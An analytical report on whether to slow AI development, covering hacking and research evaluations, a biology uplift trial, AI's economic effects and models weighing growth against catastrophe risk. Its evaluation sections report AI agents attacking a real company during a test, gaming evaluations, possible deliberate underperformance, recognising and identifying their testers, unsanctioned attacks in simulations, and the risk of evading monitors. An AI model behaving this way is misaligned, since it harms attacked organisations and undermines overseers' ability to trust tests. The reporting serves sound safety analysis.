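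Still, a list of incidents doesn't show how often such things happen. The figure of seven hundred agents out of tens of thousands comes from one unusually hard test with reduced protections, so it is little help in estimating the chance that an agent booking someone's travel will attack a website. Reports are also incomplete. Until laws on reporting incidents take full effect, the public learns mostly about the ones that companies choose to disclose or that victims notice. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.

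### Breaking into a simulated company

In a test, researchers can control the conditions and repeat the attempt, which they can't do with a real incident. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

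Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model first beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

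The attack was easier than it would be in practice because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. That seems right, but a thief who stole the model could remove its safeguards, and a developer may test a model without them, as OpenAI did in July, so switching them off was appropriate for judging those situations.

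The lack of defenders is a bigger gap in the tests. AISI has said its simulated networks lack the security staff and tools an attacker would face at a well-defended organisation, and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. A model that can make mistakes for 15 hours unnoticed may do much worse when any mistake could expose it. However, Hugging Face did have defenders, and the agents still got far into its systems.

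It is not very reassuring when a model fails a test either. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet copies of it took part in the July attack, mostly alongside copies of a research model of similar size that performed better. A model working with hundreds of other agents may do things it cannot do in a test. AISI has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve.

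Other hacking tests show a similar but less dramatic trend. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as on simulations. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy problems rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any problems in the top tier, so some work that expert attackers might do was still beyond these models.

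AISI tracks the trend by the longest tasks that a model completes with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

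### When a model recognises a test

All these results depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, even if it recognises the test. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on AISI's own research platform and took some precautions to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

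The main worry with a test of ability is usually cheating, which AISI found in every one of its hacking evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the designers did not intend gets a score that overstates the skill they meant to measure. It may also have shown a different, unwanted skill. A model could also fail on purpose, which would make its score too low.

Tests of behaviour are affected more. If an agent acts well because it suspects that someone is watching, hundreds of clean runs may reveal little about what it does when it thinks nobody is. But in the July attack, the agents knew they were in a test and thought constantly about the scorer, and they still attacked a real company. Recognising a test therefore does not always make a model behave better.

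### Doing AI research

Hacking ability matters for the damage a model could do now, while research ability matters for how quickly later models arrive, because AI could improve itself recursively. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research ability, how efficiently a model chooses experiments and learns from their results.

The researchers wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and kept them secret so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least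 two experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and only the best human attempt on each problem counted.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the models and the experts needed for their experiments. If an expert used 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. With only eight problems, the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is better than the best expert. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

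The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Recent models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Looking only at the multiplier could therefore exaggerate the growth in AI research ability.

The results also somewhat overstate how well the models would do in real research, because each task came with a quick and accurate score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The experts' solutions had none either, so this may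 reflect how little anyone can invent in 40 hours of computing as much as it reflects the models' limits.

TasteVal does not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving, which is harder to test than choosing experiments for a given problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents fell well short, and generating many times more proposals did not close the gap. They were better at identifying a field's general direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. But the comparison uses human choices as the standard, so it gives no credit for good ideas that no human pursued.

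Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecast of AI progress. The probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. It assumes that the trend will continue, and that a trend measured on small problems with one chip also holds for projects that use thousands of chips.

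Progress in general ability seems to have sped up somewhat, but far less than progress in efficiency at experiments. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their multiplier with this index, and their figures imply that the index rose by roughly 13 points a year before December 2025 and 18 points a year afterwards. A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger, so a regulator could use the index to see that models are improving steadily, but not to work out when one becomes able to do serious harm.

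### Helping novices in a biology laboratory

Much of the evidence on whether AI could help novices make biological weapons comes from written questions, on which leading models now outperform experts. A randomised trial can test this more directly by comparing people who have AI's help with similar people who do not.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups attempted the same laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance.

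AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group did show some weaker signs of a benefit, doing slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tending to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

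The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent biologists in two months, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Models have improved a great deal since, and the trial did not cover people with some training, who might be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

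Even so, the result should make people more cautious about inferring danger directly from benchmark scores. Physical skill and patience still mattered in the laboratory, and a model that can answer an expert's question may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. These obstacles offer less protection against hacking, because an agent can carry out the whole attack itself.

### Are safeguards falling behind?

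Many of those who want a slowdown argue that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the safeguards against them. The evidence for fast growth in capabilities is strong, at least in hacking and in some kinds of research. Comparing that growth with progress on safeguards is harder because none of these studies tracks safeguards over time in the same way, such as by estimating a doubling time for the ability to keep an agent under control.

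The evidence on particular safeguards is mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was already building lessons from the Hugging Face attack into its next generation of models. The next month AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had, targeting software that other organisations rely on. This suggests that the lessons had not been enough, although a more capable model may also succeed at attacks that earlier ones would have failed at. Earlier in the year, AISI had published an automated method for getting around the protections on even the best-defended models.

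A company's safeguards also stop working once someone else can run a similar model. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would keep up with the latest jumps. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before training. AISI found that this worked well for some biological models, but further training by a user might undo it.

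The July attack supports a narrower version of the claim. OpenAI had not turned on a monitoring system that would probably have helped. A rule requiring companies to monitor their internal tests would have addressed that failure more directly than a pause, without slowing development much. But it would not protect against a model that learns to evade the monitor.

Tests are a safeguard too, since companies and governments use them to decide which models need stronger protections. AISI's experience with them is discouraging. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the models solved Zero Energy at the first attempt, as Constantin reported. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles in slightly less time than that.

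## What AI has added to the economy so far, and what it has cost

Any slowdown would delay some of AI's economic benefits, so the size of those benefits so far matters. By late 2026 AI had set off an enormous boom in data centre construction. There was much less evidence that people produced more by using AI, or that many had lost their jobs because of it. Most of the good data come from the United States.

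### Spending on data centres

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. The first estimate already showed business investment growing at its fastest rate since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Goldman Sachs economists calculate that annual US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches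 the layoff math*.

Spending on AI overstates its contribution to growth, because GDP measures what a country produces and the United States buys much of its AI hardware abroad. When an American company installs an imported chip in a data centre, statisticians add the purchase to investment and then subtract it as an import, so the chip itself adds nothing to GDP. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) had reached a similar conclusion from the first estimate of that quarter's GDP, calling AI's net contribution "more modest" than the spending suggested.

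In *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported one firm's estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American GDP growth in the third quarter. It concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back. That conclusion counts the imports subtracted from GDP but ignores that the same equipment was added to GDP as investment. Imports were also unusually high that quarter because buyers wanted to avoid a coming 15% tariff on some silicon products.

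Chinn's calculation does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs Americans. AI's net contribution to growth was therefore probably positive, but much smaller than the investment figures suggest. GDP also includes the cost of a new data centre whether or not it turns out to be useful.

This spending also takes workers and materials away from other projects. The economist Dean Baker writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Baker also mentions deportations as a cause, and high interest rates discourage building too. Many economists blame AI borrowing for most of the past year's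 rise of about one percentage point in long-term US interest rates, although Baker has doubts.

A pause in training larger models would probably reduce this spending first, because companies build many of the data centres for models that do not exist yet. American builders, shareholders and the countries that export chips would bear the losses. Spending would not drop to its 2022 level, since companies also need data centres to run the models they already have.

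### Output per hour of work

If people produce more by using AI, output per hour should eventually rise. In US businesses outside farming, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the whole year the increase was 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

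Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle. AI may explain part of that improvement, but the period of faster growth began three years before the release of ChatGPT. Manufacturing has shared little in the improvement, and its output per hour fell slightly over the past year.

A real benefit from AI could still be too small to see in these figures. Lichtenberg reported from a government survey that only 25% of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. If AI made people 14% more productive at tasks that fill a tenth of all working hours, national output per hour would rise by about 1.2%, possibly over several years. That would be worth roughly $400 billion a year, but nobody could reliably distinguish it from the ordinary ups and downs of productivity.

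Workers have received little of the recent gain. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, and the share of output that went to workers fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. That share was falling long before companies used generative AI, so AI is at most one cause. But the decline means that an increase in output, whatever its cause, may benefit business owners much more than their employees.

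### Studies of workers who use AI

Researchers can isolate AI's effect more easily by comparing people who have it with people who don't. In an early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised hourly productivity by 14% on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved most, by about a third, while the best hardly improved.

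METR got a very different result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster. *IACDM* (2026), a proposal for safer ways of programming with AI, cites this gap between perceived and actual speed as its main motivation. The gap is also a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

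METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded that it could not trust the results because more and more programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refused probably included many of the people AI helps most, so the experiment probably understated AI's benefits. Still, the programmers in the first trial had also believed that AI was helping them, so their refusal to work without it is weak evidence that AI saves time.

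*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, gives some idea of how the result changed by looking at the nine programmers who took part in both experiments. In the second, they took 18% less time with AI by one method of averaging and 25% less by another. The re-analysis drew no further conclusion because the group was so small and METR had warned about who had dropped out.

The 2025 slowdown is also less certain than it looks. The re-analysis reproduced METR's figure exactly, but a method better suited to such a small group gave a plausible range from 0.2% less time with AI to 41.6% more, which just includes no effect. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. A programmer who knows which tasks to give to AI might save time even if the average programmer is slowed down by it.

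Studies of AI's effect on programming have mostly been small or artificial. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of productivity, half of them in laboratories and only three inside companies. Six tested GitHub Copilot, one of the earliest AI coding assistants. AI companies have usually replaced a model by the time researchers have run and published a trial of it. Researchers have yet to do most of the studies that could measure any benefits from the agents of late 2026, which can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

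Saving time on a task also may not mean less work. The workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI work 90 minutes more per day than those who do not (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The comparison was not randomised, and busy people may be more likely to try AI.

### Cheaper AI and dearer computers

The price of AI has fallen far too quickly for any of these studies to capture. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting a model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

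That example is a 750-fold fall, far steeper than the average, and the size of the fall depends heavily on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to usefulness, since a cheaper model with the same score may make different mistakes.

Most of the benefit from these falling prices goes to users, including small firms and people in poor countries who could not have afforded AI this capable a year earlier. Attackers also benefit, as the falling cost of breaking into AISI's simulated network showed.

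Cheaper models have not reduced total spending, because companies use far more of them and keep training larger ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This demand also makes ordinary computers more expensive, including laptops for schools that never use AI. Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

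### Jobs lost and jobs added

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would have if it had followed the broader construction trend since 2022. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show whether AI has created jobs overall.

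Lichtenberg explains that this does not work because the first number leaves out jobs that companies quietly left unfilled, and the second estimates work that ends when the builders finish. In June, Goldman's own model estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The losses and gains also go to different people, since few graphic designers retrain as electricians. Goldman sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

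A company's explanation for a layoff also doesn't establish its cause. Some managers may blame AI to avoid telling investors about falling sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 five months later, in October. A decline in AI's ability to do office work cannot explain that drop. The firm's Andy Challenger pointed out in April that companies were spending salary money on AI whether or not AI was doing the work. People laid off for that reason lose their jobs because of the AI boom, even though no software has replaced them.

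Payroll records are better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. By September 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers saw no such decline. The researchers allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales, and found much the same result when they left out technology companies. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Stanford study from August 2026 put the shortfall at about 19%.

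Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does the work itself, not in those where it assists people. This result is hard to explain without AI, although it does not come from an experiment that assigned AI to occupations at random.

Slower hiring may matter more than layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warned that high interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the gap. Both began around the time ChatGPT was released, so a comparison with the old trend cannot separate their effects from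 AI's.

Young people appear to have the most trouble getting hired, but older people may suffer more when they lose a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found layoffs hit workers aged 35 and over the hardest, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer.

We can compare an early productivity study of call centres with what happened there later. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and 2024. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment in middle-income countries grew in step with other office work. Since then it has stalled or declined while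 other office work has kept growing.

In those countries, only about 11% of the call-centre workers who leave move to technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Companies save on support costs, and may pass some of the saving on to their customers. The least experienced agents gained most from AI in the 2023 study, but three years later people like them are finding it harder to get call-centre jobs.

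The Philippine outsourcing industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). That figure includes other office work as well as call centres, so call centres could be shrinking even if it is correct. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI might help workers abroad by making it easier to trade labour across languages. Research by Brynjolfsson found that automatic translation on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%.

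### Borrowing and electricity

AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for their data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England estimates that these firms could owe slightly more than $4 trillion in total. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure is far larger than the debt on their books because it includes leases, promises to buy equipment and guarantees of other companies' debts.

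The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth but calls its financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, so trouble at either company may hurt the other. The Bank thinks these connections make it increasingly likely that stress in one area will spread to another. Shareholders and the companies' executives would take most of the profit if the investment succeeded, but losses could reach pension savers and borrowers who never chose to take that risk.

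Lenders and shareholders have paid for future models as well as existing ones, so a sudden halt could itself cause the losses that worry the Bank. That is a reason to prefer pacing, or a pause that companies can prepare for, but not a good reason to wait, because the debt is growing and the same halt would do more damage in two years' time. The losses could also come without government action. The Bank says that uncertainty about AI companies' future earnings has already made asset prices more volatile.

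Data centres also compete for electricity. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reported that they used about 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment were limiting growth. Companies have planned far more data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can now support.

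The projection could easily be wrong, because it depends on how many of these data centres companies finish and how efficient their chips become. People near a cluster of data centres live with the construction and may face higher bills, while customers all over the world use the models. If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. Regulators can prevent much of this by making AI companies pay for their own connections, without limiting which models they train.

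### Benefits and dangers missing from the statistics

Economic statistics leave out some of AI's benefits. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a diagnosis or write to a landlord may be much better off, but GDP hardly changes. The modest gains measured so far are also a poor guide to future ones. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. AI could take as long to raise productivity, or it could become able to do most office work and transform the economy within a few years.

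The statistics also do not measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. If AI had carried a 1% chance of disaster in each of the past four years, there would still have been a 96% chance of avoiding one, and in that case the figures for growth, prices and jobs would have been the same as if there had been no risk. Even a large measured gain therefore could not show that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. To compare them, economists have to build models with assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would give up to avoid it.

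## How economists weigh faster growth against the risk of catastrophe

Economists usually put a price on danger by looking at how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 for a job that adds one chance in 10,000 of dying, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million, and one of them is expected to die. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Economists can use the same method to put a price on a pause in AI development, although several of the inputs are little better than guesses.

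### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose AI will add 5 percentage points to yearly economic growth, far more than anyone has measured so far, and a pause delays this by one year. Growth is just as fast afterwards but starts from a lower level, so income in every later year is about 5% lower than it would have been without the pause.

To add up losses in different years, economists discount later ones, counting a dollar next year as worth somewhat less than a dollar today. If the discount rate is two percentage points higher than the growth rate of income, each year's income counts for about 2% less than the previous year's. All future income is then worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, years of income at today's level. Losing 5% of that means losing 2.5 years of income, or $225,000 for someone earning $90,000 a year.

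If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 2.25% chance of death is worth $225,000. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 2.25 percentage points. The break-even cut in risk is (*a* × *y*) ÷ (*k* × *V*), where *a* is the growth that AI adds, *y* is yearly income, *k* is the gap between the discount rate and growth, and *V* is the value of a life.

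| Change to the example | Cost of the delay per person | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $225,000 | 2.25 |
| AI adds 1 point to growth | $45,000 | 0.45 |
| AI adds 10 points to growth | $450,000 | 4.5 |
| Discount rate 1 point above growth | $450,000 | 4.5 |
| Discount rate 4 points above growth | $112,500 | 1.1 |
| Income of $45,000 | $112,500 | 1.1 |
| Life valued at $5 million | $225,000 | 4.5 |
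| Life valued at $20 million | $225,000 | 1.1 |

If the chance of catastrophe is only 1%, even a pause that removed all of the risk would fall short of the required 2.25-point reduction. If the chance is 5%, the median answer to one question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a one-year pause would have to remove nearly half of the risk.

The result also depends on whose lives and incomes count. The example counts all future lost income but only the deaths of people alive now, although much of that income would go to people not yet born. Counting only the next 40 years of income lowers the break-even figure to about 1.2 points. If future generations are instead counted on both sides, and preventing their lives makes extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today, a cut of about 0.2 points is enough to justify the delay.

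Counting the lives AI could save shifts the result the other way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die each day. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. If AI medicine would halve the death rate, a year's delay adds nearly 0.4 percentage points to the average person's risk of dying, and the break-even figure rises to about 2.6 points.

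The example probably overstates the cost of a pause in training, since existing models would stay in use. It also assumes that losing 5% of income is equally serious no matter how rich people become, and changing that assumption greatly changes the result.

### How quickly extra income loses its value

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in an economics journal in 2024, models a society that has a powerful AI and chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate *g*, which Jones sets at 10%, so it rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), where *e* is about 2.718. Each year of running the AI also carries a risk of human extinction, δ (delta), so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). If humanity survives, people go on consuming at the level they have reached.

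Whether to run the AI for another year depends on *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by *g*, but it also brings an expected loss of δ × *v* in the same units, where δ is the yearly risk of catastrophe. Society should therefore keep running the AI until *v* reaches *g* ÷ δ. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, that happens when *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

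As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. The speed of that rise depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls by half if γ is 1, and by three quarters if γ is 2. With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
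|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In Jones's model, if γ (how quickly extra consumption loses value) is 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to become 55 times richer. That result assumes a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop using the AI once *v* (the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption) reaches 5. Since *v* is already 6, society should never start the AI, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the model explains why people disagree but can't show who is right.

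When γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how good a year of life can be, however much someone consumes. Jones shows how much this matters in a second model, where adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁, where U₀ is people's total expected future welfare without AI and U₁ is the same total if AI goes well. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

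| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI brings 10% growth | If it brings infinite consumption at once | If it brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of catastrophe, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Poorer people could therefore reasonably accept more risk for growth than richer people.

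The same reasoning changes the break-even example. In a standard formula, the discount rate equals people's impatience plus γ times the growth rate. If impatience is 2% a year and γ is 1, the discount rate is always two percentage points above growth, as the example assumed. If γ is 2 and the economy grows at 7% with AI, the discount rate is nine points above growth. The cost of a year's delay then falls from $225,000 to $50,000, and the break-even cut in risk falls from 2.25 points to 0.5. An argument about economic gains therefore depends largely on how much those gains would matter to people who are already rich.

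Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and acknowledges that delaying could be best for that reason. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include growth from sources other than AI and pauses for safety work, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found a mistake in the code for choosing the length of a pause. In the corrected version, pausing was best in some cases that the original had missed.

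### The lives lost by waiting

Longer lives are a much stronger reason than higher incomes to accept some risk from AI. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life aren't subject to the upper limit on the value of extra consumption. They can also be compared directly with a risk of death, since both affect life expectancy.

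Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction in Jones's model. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If AI does nothing for health, discounting the future less heavily lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because many future generations would live longer.

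The 91% figure is hard to take as practical advice. It is that high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. Both versions treat a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

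Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives to its extreme. He counts only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

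A launch can also be delayed, so Bostrom asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces *p*, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and m₁ the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). Rearranging his formula shows that it is best to wait while *p* is greater than (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Once *p* falls to that level, waiting longer would lose more lives to ordinary deaths than it would save through safety.

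If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is about 19%. The best delay is then 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%, about eight months for 20%, and zero for 5%. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20% rises to 2.6 years.

So even under the model's best schedule, people might launch a system with a 19% chance of killing everyone. This is because the model counts only people alive now, most of whom would die within a few decades anyway. It would be a terrible policy for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues. Bostrom says he left future generations for later work and that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

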